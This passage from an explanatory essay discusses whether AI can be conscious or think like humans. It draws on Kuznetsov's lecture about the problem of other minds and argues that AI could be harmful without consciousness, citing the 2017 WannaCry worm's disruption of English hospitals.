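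This reply would protect him from refutation, but it would also make "impossible" very hard to defend. hardproblem.ru's *How Should We Think About Artificial Intelligence Consciousness?* (2026) describes a lecture in which Anton Kuznetsov approached the question through the problem of other minds. People cannot observe one another's experiences directly, so they have to infer them, and the inference is harder with machines. Kuznetsov argued that there is no theory of consciousness or reliable test that could decide whether an AI is conscious. Without either, nobody can show that a machine is conscious or rule out conscious machines for good. Kuznetsov expects a gradual change in people's concepts to do more to settle the question than any scientific discovery.

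Savelyev's claim would be easier to defend if it were only about human-like thought. Human thinking develops in a body that gets hungry and tired, and through years of living among other people. A machine without these experiences would probably not think exactly as a person does. This narrower claim would also fit Savelyev's view that social selection shaped the human brain, but it is modest, and many people who worry about AI would accept it.

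The threat from AI could be real even if either version of his claim is true, because software can do serious harm without consciousness or human-like thought. In 2017, the WannaCry computer worm, which had neither, forced hospitals in England to cancel thousands of appointments.
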